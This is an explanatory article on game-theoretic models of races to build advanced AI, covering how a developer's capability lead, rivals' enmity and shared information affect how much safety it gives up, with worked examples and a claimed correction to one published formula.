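# Formal models of AI races and how a developer's lead affects its safety

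## What is a race model, and what do "capability gap" and "safety" mean in one?

A race model is a small mathematical game in which two or more developers compete to finish a powerful and dangerous technology first, and each can go faster by taking less care. A developer may be a company, a research team or a state. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out when competition pushes developers into risks they would all rather avoid. The technology is usually advanced artificial intelligence (AI), though the same games fit a new weapon or an engineered pathogen. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the field's usual starting point.

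A result in a race model is a theorem about hypothetical developers, and it is guaranteed only where the model's assumptions hold. Some authors also put in numbers from surveys or the news, but these only illustrate the theorem. Evidence of what real companies and governments do has to come from observing them.

### Why cut safety if a disaster would hurt you too?

Making AI safer takes time and money that a company could otherwise use to finish sooner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a careful company does: curate data, run tests, research social effects, and sometimes give up a lucrative product altogether. The more the first company to finish stands to gain, the more a company gives up by being careful. Race models are built on this trade-off between safety and speed.

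*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives an example from an older technology. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy complex life on Earth. His calculations had flaws, but physicists kept worrying until the Trinity test of 1945, which they held anyway, partly because they feared a German bomb. That fear cannot have been the only reason. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

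A small example shows how the trade-off can trap even developers that fully understand it. Two equally able companies, A and B, each choose once whether to work carefully or hurry, without knowing the other's choice. A careful company's technology never causes a disaster, while a hurried company's has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, it finishes first. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, finishing first without a disaster is worth 1 to a company, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever caused it. If the rival finishes first without a disaster, the outcome is worth something in between, here 0.5.

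| | B works carefully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | A gets 0.75, B gets 0.75 | A gets 0.40, B gets 0.80 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 0.80, B gets 0.40 | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.60 |

The two companies are the *players*. Each number is a *payoff*, the average value of an outcome to that player. When both are careful, each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. A company that hurries alone always wins but keeps its prize only 80 per cent of the time, so its payoff is 0.80. Its careful rival gets 80 per cent of 0.5, or 0.40. When both hurry, each gets 80 per cent of 0.75, or 0.60.

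A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B is careful, A's best response is to hurry, because 0.80 is more than 0.75. If B hurries, A's best response is still to hurry, because 0.60 is more than 0.40. The same is true for B. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to hurry, which gives each 0.60, although each would get 0.75 if both were careful. This pattern is called the Prisoners' Dilemma.

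Suppose instead that hurrying causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time. A company that hurries alone now gets 0.70, less than the 0.75 it gets when both are careful, so two careful companies have no reason to change. Two hurrying companies have no reason to change either, because each gets about 0.53 and would get 0.35 if it alone became careful. The game now has two equilibria, like the stag hunt that opens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, where two hunters catch a deer only if each trusts the other not to run off after a hare. Askell and colleagues list trust among five factors that help developers cooperate. In this example, company A should be careful only if it thinks the probability that B will be careful is above roughly 78 per cent.

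Race models assume a real prize for finishing first. Askell and colleagues concede that the prize may be small or absent, since a late entrant can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. Race models mostly describe a world where such pressures are absent or come too late.

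### Capability, safety level, enmity and disaster

In the 2013 model, each developer has a *capability*, which is how well it can build the technology if it takes no safety precautions. It also chooses a *safety level* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its technology works without causing a *disaster*, an outcome that harms every developer, including the winner. In the example, the careful company has a safety level of 1 and the hurrying company has a safety level of 0.8.

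The *capability gap* is the leader's capability minus that of the next developer, the laggard. Because capability and safety are measured in the same units, a developer can trade safety for speed one for one. Suppose company A leads by 0.3 and B drops its safety level from 1 to 0.8. B gains 0.2 and still loses, so A can stay fully careful. If A leads by only 0.1, the same cut puts B in front, and A has to consider cutting safety too. The 2013 model's equations make this comparison exact.

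Capability is an abstract quantity that papers define differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states and defines capability as a combination of computing power, research progress and GDP. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds.

The meaning of safety varies more between models, which matters when comparing their results. In the 2013 model, each developer chooses its own safety level, and only the winner's level counts. In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's carelessness adds to the danger too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and no firm chooses a safety level. The threshold might stand for the state of research on making AI behave as intended or for the readiness of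 institutions. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm's capability passes the threshold. Being safe then means holding capability back to what people know how to control, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

*Enmity* is how much a player loses if its rival wins safely. At 0, a player does not care who wins and has no reason to hurry. At 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The example set enmity at 0.5. As an illustration, Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, which excludes players that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be many times worse than defeat.

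### Choosing once and choosing again

The example is a *one-shot*, or static, game, in which each player chooses once and cannot take the choice back. The 2013 model is also one-shot. The paper suggests how developers might drift towards the equilibrium, with one team trimming its precautions a little, the others trimming theirs in reply, and so on until nobody gains by trimming further. But it calculates only the equilibrium, not the steps leading to it.

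In a *dynamic* model, the players see some of each other's progress and choose again. Stafford and colleagues model two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by luck. In each period, each state either waits or deploys one of two versions of the technology, a stronger one or a weaker one that it understands better. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from a full pause to the maximum.

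When players can choose more than once, the capability gap can change because a laggard may catch up. A developer can also make its speed depend on its rival's, going slowly as long as the rival does and speeding up as soon as the rival does. This threat should influence the rival only if the developer would carry it out. Researchers therefore usually require a stricter equilibrium in dynamic models, in which each player's plan remains its best response at every later point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach.

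Players tend to cooperate more in repeated games, because they can earn trust early and punish a betrayal later. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-shot games are more likely to err towards pessimism, though they add that very fast progress in AI could make the real contest resemble a one-shot game. Roussel and colleagues, whose model is one-shot, expect that in a longer game a state might pause only until the gain from extra safety fell below the gain from getting in before its opponent.

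### Patent races and arms races

Economists wrote the first formal models of technology races to study patents. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues observed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in most earlier models a firm's past research did not affect its current chance of discovery, so no firm could get ahead and all of them competed hard to the end. Their own models let a firm get ahead and produced very different results.

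In the first, the patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two that both continue until one succeeds. A firm with a tiny head start drives its rival out immediately, because the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The laggard foresees that it will have to quit then, so it quits now to save money.

In another of their races, each firm can advance zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. A firm one step behind sometimes drops out and sometimes sprints, provided the finish is near enough. Firms that are level near the finish both sprint. The shorter the delay, the smaller the lead needed to make a rival drop out.

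Other work from the 1980s also found that large gaps discourage laggards. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes.

Political scientists came to race models through the study of arms races. They mainly study whether a build-up leads to war, and how uncertainty about a rival's strength or intentions affects that. Emery and colleagues distinguish arms races, in which rivals often compete to have more of an existing weapon, from races to develop a new technology, in which the work itself can go wrong. For example, pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, which was dangerous even without a war.

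### What a shared disaster changes

Fudenberg and Koh say that a shared risk of disaster distinguishes their model from the patent race models of the 1980s. In much of that older literature, as Stafford and colleagues point out, the waste is the money that losing firms spend on research. When developers share the risk of disaster, one can regret winning if it cut too much safety to do so. Each also has a new reason to go first, which is to stop a more reckless rival from winning.

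Even a terrible disaster need not make everyone careful. If the risk is again 20 per cent but a disaster is worth minus 10 instead of 0, hurrying is plainly foolish against a careful rival. Against a hurrying rival, a company gets minus 1.4 by hurrying and minus 1.6 by being careful, so it still hurries. If it were careful, the rival would win with a dangerous technology, and the company would bear the same risk without any chance of the prize. Making the disaster a hundred times worse lowers both figures equally and leaves the difference between them at 0.2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on a similar cancellation. In its model, winner and loser bear the catastrophe alike, so it drops out of the conditions that determine the equilibrium, and the players race however large it is.

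The cancellation in the example depends on the careful company being certain to lose. Luck plays a larger part in Roussel and colleagues' model, so a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely, and pausing does lower the risk. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, luck matters fairly little, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a figure the researchers base on surveys of experts. By their formulas, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if a disaster would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If its rival races, it should pause only if a disaster would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two figures, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

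Research on race models since 2013 has repeatedly addressed two questions. The first is how a larger capability gap affects safety. The patent race models suggest that a larger gap should make the race safer, since a comfortable leader can take precautions and a distant laggard has little reason to race. But a laggard that greatly fears its rival's victory might take more risks instead of giving up. The second question is how developers' knowledge of their rivals affects safety. Disclosure could show two developers either that they are far enough apart to relax or that they are so close that each is tempted to cut corners.

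## How does a leader's margin set how much safety it gives up?

The two companies in the earlier example were equally capable, and each could only hurry or take care. Armstrong and colleagues' model lets developers differ in capability and choose any safety level from 0 to 1. When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's equilibrium safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes every precaution when it is far ahead but hardly any when a rival is close behind.

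### The rules of the game

Armstrong and colleagues published the model in October 2013 as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016. Any number of teams can take part. Before the race, each team receives a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level, s. As before, the team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its technology works with probability s.

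The payoffs are also the same: 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for losing to a safe winner. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 gets 0.6 on average. If enmity is 0.5 (e = 0.5), a loser gets 0.3 on average, so losers also benefit from the winner's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a disaster that destroys everything the technology could offer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the game also fits a smaller accident, provided it leaves all the firms with nothing, for example by causing a complete ban on the technology.

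The leader's formula applies when all capabilities are public. Teams that know only their own capability, or nobody's, choose differently.

### How far the laggard will follow

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the laggard has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If both took every precaution, the leader would win. But the laggard could tie by lowering its safety level to 0.7, and win by lowering it slightly more. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, while losing to a leader that takes every precaution would be worth only 0.5. The laggard therefore prefers to cut safety, and the leader has to cut it as well to stay ahead.

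To match a leader whose safety level is s, the laggard must lower its own to s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It wants to win only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which rearranges to es > Δ, or s > Δ/e. If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, the laggard gains by overtaking. Once the leader comes down to Δ/e, the laggard does at least as well by losing to a fairly careful rival as by winning with a more dangerous technology.

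In the example, Δ/e is 0.3 divided by 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the probability of disaster is 0.4. The laggard could match the leader's score with a safety level of 0.3, but winning that way is worth 0.3, the same as losing. In equilibrium the laggard chooses that level, and the leader wins because ties go to the leader. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, it would lose the race and get 0.15 instead of 0.6.

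When the gap is at least as large as enmity, the laggard does not want to overtake even a fully careful leader, so the leader can take every precaution. The table gives the leader's safety level for several gaps and degrees of enmity. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

| Capability gap (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
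| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If enmity is 0.5 and the gap Δ shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the probability of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 per cent. With more than two developers, Δ is the gap between the top two, because anyone further back has even less to gain from catching up.

Suppose we measure capability in time, and full precautions would delay either company by a year. A gap of 0.3 is then a lead of 3.6 months. With enmity at 0.5, the leader spends 7.2 months on precautions, twice its lead. It can do this because the laggard spends 3.6 months on its own precautions. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions, so the leader can spend only its 3.6-month lead on them.

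The top row of the table shows the most extreme result. In the earlier example, two equal companies could cut their safety level only to 0.8. If they can cut as far as they like, each can always win by cutting slightly more than the other, and the extra risk is tiny compared with what it gains by winning. Neither has a reason to stop until both reach 0 and disaster is certain. This happens even if enmity is 0.01, meaning the companies barely care who wins.

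The host's notes in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discuss why a team with any lead still keeps some precautions. If safety only slowed a team down, nobody would invest in it. But the winner has to live with the technology it builds. A team that spends nothing on safety would win a world worth nothing, so it would often accept a lower chance of winning a more valuable one.

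Δ/e is the safest of several possible equilibria. In the example, a leader at 0.5 and a laggard at 0.2 would also be in equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing its own choice alone. But the laggard has no good reason to choose 0.2, because winning at that safety level would be worth less to it than the 0.25 it gets by losing. Game theorists usually discard equilibria that depend on such choices. If these equilibria were kept, the leader's safety level could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

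### Why more skill and less enmity lower the risk

The maximum capability, µ, determines how large the gaps between teams tend to be, though it does not appear in Δ/e. Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by 1. If µ is 10, capabilities range over ten units, and a team that abandons every precaution gains only one. If µ is 0.1, no team can lead by more than 0.1, so a small cut in safety outweighs any difference in capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore treat µ as the importance of capability compared with risk-taking, while Bova and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

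With two developers, the gap averages a third of µ, and small gaps are more likely than large ones. Averaging the leader's risk over all possible gaps gives the probability of disaster before chance has assigned the capabilities. For two developers, Armstrong and colleagues' formula simplifies to:

- 1 − µ/(3e), if µ is less than e
- e/µ − e²/(3µ²), if µ is at least e

When enmity (e) is 0.5, the probability of disaster is about 67 per cent if µ is 0.5, 42 per cent if µ is 1, 23 per cent if µ is 2 and 5 per cent if µ is 10. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of e to µ, so halving enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling µ. These averages assume that every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely. The rule Δ/e does not need that assumption because it takes the gap as given.

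Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, which depends largely on the technology. At best, funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Enmity looks easier to change, and they suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

The laggard is the one comparing s − Δ with (1 − e)s, so e is the laggard's enmity towards the leader. Even a leader that bore its rival no ill will would prefer to win, because the technology would be safer in its own hands, so the leader's own enmity does not affect the result. A leader that wants to take more precautions therefore has to make its own victory less threatening to the laggard.

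Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, under which firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, because the loser values some of what the winner gives away. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, suppose each firm values a donated share of the prize at 60 per cent of a share it keeps. If both pledge half the prize, then by their formulas the effective enmity falls to about 0.31, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.6 to 0.96. The leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.77, since it gives up part of the prize but is much less likely to lose all of it. The laggard's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.53. A leader already far enough ahead to choose full safety would only lose by signing. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

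Fear of disaster also lowers enmity, because enmity is the loss from a rival's safe win divided by the loss from a disaster. In the earlier example where a disaster is worth minus 10, a developer loses 0.5 if its rival wins safely and 11 in a disaster, so enmity is only about 0.045. A gap of 0.05 would then be enough for the leader to take every precaution. With no gap, the two developers in this model would still undercut each other until neither took any precautions, however bad a disaster would be.

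### Which assumptions the rule needs

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out of their model, including uncertain information about capabilities, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They judged the simple model "enough to gain useful insights". In the abstract of the 2016 version, they say that if the results persist in more realistic models, they point to ways of making AI safer.

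The rule depends most directly on the assumption that the better performer always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this a strong assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes wins. Their model adds *decisiveness*, m, which measures how reliably the higher score wins. A developer whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). When m is 0 the race is a coin toss, and when m is 10 a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning. The 2013 model is the limit as m approaches infinity. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology improves on an existing one.

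When luck affects who wins, a race between equal developers no longer ends in certain disaster. Suppose both have safety level s and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, x. Its chance of winning rises by mx/4, and winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by x/2, because it wins half the time and its technology is then x less safe. The two effects balance at an equilibrium safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With m at 10 and enmity at 0.5, that level is 0.4, compared with 0 without luck.

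Luck makes much less difference when the gap is wider. With the same m and e and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is about 0.64 and the laggard's about 0.45. The probability of disaster is 41 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the simple rule. A larger gap still lowers risk, but the steep rise in risk as the gap approaches zero comes largely from assuming that the better performer always wins.

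The order of choices also matters. In the 2013 game, all developers choose at the same time and cannot change their choices. The leader's safety level is still Δ/e if it commits first and the laggard then replies. But if the laggard commits first, the leader can be fully safe with any lead. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level nearly 0.1 above the laggard's and still win. Since the laggard cannot win, its best choice is to take full precautions so that the leader can do the same. The leader then gets 1 and the laggard 0.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 when they choose at the same time.

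This result holds only if the laggard cannot change its mind, because once the leader has settled on full safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.9. Real developers often revise their plans, and a company may add precautions late in a race if its managers come to believe their next system is dangerous. A model in which everyone chooses once leaves out such revisions.

The rule also treats the capability gap as fixed before the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the gap depends partly on the speeds the firms choose. In one pattern of behaviour they study, the laggard always races, while the leader runs a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, using up its lead. In the 2013 model, the gap, Δ, stays the same however much the leader spends on precautions. A wider gap also never raises the risk in that model,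 whereas in Stafford and colleagues' dynamic model it can when enmity is high.

### Is safety really a dial that slows you down?

In the 2013 model, a developer can give up all of its precautions, and each unit it gives up adds the same amount of speed. Changing either assumption greatly changes the result. Roussel and colleagues allow only two safety levels, 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing can make up a gap of more than 0.15 only with luck. Suppose that luck matters fairly little, that the winner takes everything and that a disaster is no worse than defeat. With a gap of 0.3, their formulas have the leader pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races but wins only about 18 per cent of the time, and the probability of disaster is about 3 per cent. With the same gap and an enmity of 1, the 2013 model's Δ/e gives a 70 per cent probability of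 disaster. Nearly all of that difference comes from how many precautions a desperate laggard can abandon.

Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, but they think it would be even more realistic to include a middle option in which a state keeps developing AI while spending more on safety.

Making precautions slow both developers less has the same effect on the leader as lowering enmity. If a unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the laggard would have to cut twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader could be twice as safe, up to the maximum of 1.

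Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the paper on cooperation with Askell and Hadfield, suggested in his comments for *Superintelligence 28* that precautions might not put a developer at a net disadvantage. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. If AI developers turned to systems that work closely with people over long periods, he argued, safety and capability might reinforce each other. Customers might also reward ethical companies, and many researchers care about safety for its own sake. If careful work makes a better product, a developer gains nothing by skipping precautions, so there is no trade-off between safety and capability to model.

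One member of the group replied that such helpful incentives should not change where people focus their efforts, because people can do the most good where incentives are harmful. That is a reason to study dangerous races, but it does not show that real companies are in one. It also does not answer Brundage's question of how much precautions slow developers down, which determines how far Δ/e applies.

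Later researchers have mostly kept the trade-off between speed and safety but changed its form. *Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from a score, while a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divides a fixed pool of industry resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites both, treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, and focuses on measuring its size.

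### Rivals that would prefer a disaster

If enmity could rise above the model's cap of 1, the algebra would need a small correction, because the laggard would be willing to match the leader at any safety level but could not go below 0. The leader could therefore always stay in front with a safety level equal to Δ, as it does when enmity is 1. With a gap of 0.3, the probability of disaster would be 70 per cent whether the laggard thought defeat was as bad as a disaster or ten times worse. A laggard that thinks defeat is worse than disaster would also have a reason to cause the disaster by some other means, which the game cannot capture.

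## Is the race safer when developers know less about each other?

The rule Δ/e applies when every developer knows every developer's capability, which game theorists call *public information*. Companies and governments usually know less. Armstrong and colleagues also solved their 2013 model for *private information*, where each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and for *no information*, where teams don't know even their own.

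In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Public information, where every team knows every team's capability, is safer than private information, where each knows only its own, if enmity is low and precautions strongly affect who wins. Otherwise private information is safer. Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck and concluded that public information is safer unless the better performer almost always wins. Their results for public information are correct, but their formula for private information is wrong, and correcting it reverses the comparison in their main example.

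### When no team knows any capability

Suppose two teams have the same safety level, s, and know only that every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, h, it overtakes a rival that would otherwise have beaten it by less than h, which happens with probability h/µ. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains esh/µ on average from the cut. It also loses h/2 on average, because it would win half the time anyway and its technology is then h less safe. The gain equals the loss when s is µ/(2e).

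With n teams, each wins one time in n, and the same reasoning gives

s = µ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.5 if µ is 0.5, and both teams take every precaution once µ reaches 1.

Ignorance makes the teams careful because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. A team that knew it was weak would expect to lose, so it would risk little by cutting precautions. If it knows nothing about the teams' strengths, it has to assume an average chance of winning and living with whatever it builds.

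Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 came close to the case where teams do not know their own capability, because organisations knew their resources and knowledge but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower limit on what a state could know, since a real state probably has some idea of how to build the technology it is racing for.

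### When each team knows only its own

A team that knows only its own capability, x, cannot react to the gap. In equilibrium, its safety level is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams this is x/(1 + e), so safety rises in proportion to capability. If enmity is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2.

The same comparison of gain and loss explains the formula. Because stronger teams take more precautions, scores lie closer together than capabilities do. A team's score is x − x/(1 + e), or ex/(1 + e), so at an enmity of 0.5 a capability lead of 0.3 becomes a score lead of only 0.1. Cutting safety by h therefore lets a team overtake rivals that are up to h(1 + e)/e more capable, which adds h(1 + e)/(eµ) to its chance of winning. Since winning is worth es, or ex/(1 + e), more than losing, the higher chance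 of winning raises the team's expected payoff by hx/µ. The team already wins with probability x/µ, so the reduced safety lowers its expected payoff by hx/µ as well. The two effects cancel at every capability, so no team gains by changing its safety level.

The table compares the two cases for a leader with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, showing its safety level against each of three laggards.

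| Laggard's capability | Leader's safety level, private information | Leader's safety level, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Disclosure helps both teams when the laggard is far behind and hurts both when it is close. The leader wins either way, and both teams benefit from its precautions, so they have the same interest. With a laggard at 0.3, disclosure raises the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. With a laggard at 0.8, it cuts the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 0.2 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.1. But the teams cannot tell which situation they are in without disclosing. If they have to decide beforehand, the choice depends on the average effect of disclosure over all the gaps that chance might produce.

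### Which case is riskier on average

For two teams, the probability of disaster before chance has assigned the capabilities is:

- with no information, 1 − µ/(2e) if µ is less than 2e, and 0 otherwise
- with private information, 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is less than 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) otherwise

The table sets these beside the public-information risk from the previous section.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
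|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, more information makes the race more dangerous. The first two rows are exceptions of a kind that Armstrong and colleagues discuss in the body of the paper. When µ is 0.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third if it knows nothing about its rival. With public information, some leaders can see that they are far enough ahead to choose a higher level.

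When µ is large, most teams are strong enough to take every precaution under private information. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ². Under public information, even a strong leader cuts safety if its rival is close. The probability of a close rival shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ, so close rivals remain a danger at values of µ where weak winners are already rare.

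Setting the two risks equal gives the point where the ranking changes. For µ of at least 1 + e, public information is riskier than private information if

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

The threshold is about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5 and about 4.07 at 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this inequality with (1 + e) cubed instead of squared, which cannot be right. The cubed version puts the threshold at 3 when enmity is 1, but the last row of the table shows that public information is already riskier when µ is 2. When enmity is above about 0.62, the ranking changes at a µ below 1 + e, where the other private-information formula applies. At an enmity of 0.9, for example, it changes at a µ of about 1.44.

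Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-author of the 2013 paper, uses the term *information hazard* for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They doubt that anyone could have much control over what teams share, and they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

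### Adding luck

All these results assume that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, solve all three cases for two states when luck also plays a part. Decisiveness, m, again measures how reliably the higher score wins. As m grows without limit, the choices under public information approach those in the 2013 model, where the leader chooses Δ/e, capped at 1, and the laggard chooses (1 − e) times that.

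Luck has two effects. It lets a laggard win more often, which is dangerous if the laggard has cut its precautions. It also makes the advantage from cutting precautions less certain, so states cut them less. With no information, only the second effect matters, because both states choose the same safety level. When µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives no risk at all until m is almost 5. The risk is about 5 per cent at an m of 6 and 12 per cent at an m of 10, and it approaches 20 per cent as m rises further and luck disappears.

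They use the same µ and enmity for their main comparison, a graph of the probability of disaster against m. The no-information curve is the lowest throughout. Private information is riskier than public information when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. In the 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues give figures on either side of the change. At an m of 4, the winner's safety level averages 0.64 with private information and 0.69 with public information. At an m of 7, the averages are 0.55 and 0.53. (The draft gives enmity as 0.2 for these figures, but at that enmity even equal rivals would take every precaution, and 0.9 reproduces them.)

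Luck already plays a small part in the race when m is 6. When µ is 1.44, the average capability gap is 0.48, and a state with that lead wins about 95 per cent of the time if both states are equally careful. This is why the paper's abstract can describe public information as less risky except when decisiveness is high.

The example is also a special case, because its µ of 1.44 is almost exactly the value at which the ranking of the two risks changes for an enmity of 0.9. By the 2013 formulas, both risks are therefore about 49.5 per cent when luck vanishes. The public-information risk rises above that figure before returning to it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it falls slightly as m increases beyond 20.

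Their explanation of the change near 6 starts with close rivals. A small cut in safety has its largest effect on who wins when two states are level, so states that know they are level both cut deeply if m is high. If m falls, the reward for cutting shrinks quickly and both become more careful. Two equal states with an enmity of 0.9 choose a safety level of 0.22 at an m of 10 and 0.56 at an m of 4. They argue that states that do not know how close they are have less reason to adjust and remain fairly careless even when luck matters.

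### An error in the private-information formula

The last step of that argument is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for private information agrees with the 2013 model in the limit without luck, but for any finite m it does not give an equilibrium of the game they describe. The derivation in the 2022 draft adds luck to the rival's capability and then treats the rival as if it chose its safety level based on that total. In the game, luck acts on the scores, after each state has subtracted its safety level from its capability. Scores are closer together than capabilities, so luck affects the result more than the formula implies.

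Suppose m is 4, µ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and both states follow the formula. A state with a middling capability of 0.72 chooses a safety level of about 0.54, and its average payoff is about 0.308. If it raised its safety level to 0.62 while its rival kept to the formula, its average payoff would be about 0.313, so the formula's choices are not an equilibrium.

Solving for choices from which neither state would deviate gives a winner's safety level of about 0.75 with private information, instead of 0.64. The same method confirms the level of 0.69 with public information. At an m of 4, the probability of disaster is therefore about 25 per cent with private information and 31 per cent with public information. In this example, adding luck favours private information, which is safer at an m of both 4 and 7, and the ranking does not change between them.

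One example does not show that secrecy is always safer when luck matters. The first two rows of the earlier table, where public information is safer without luck, are still correct. But the evidence for a general rule that disclosure is better in uncertain races comes from the mistaken formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drew on that rule when they concluded, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also cautioned readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own, and urged them to test its assumptions against real races.

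Emery and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson for AI in 2022. They reasoned that if developers can reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, small differences in performance may settle the race, and developers would reduce the risk by hiding how well they are doing. If success depends on finding an unknown method, they argued, m is lower and openness is better. The corrected figures at an enmity of 0.9 fit the advice to hide performance in the first case, but not the advice to be open in the second.

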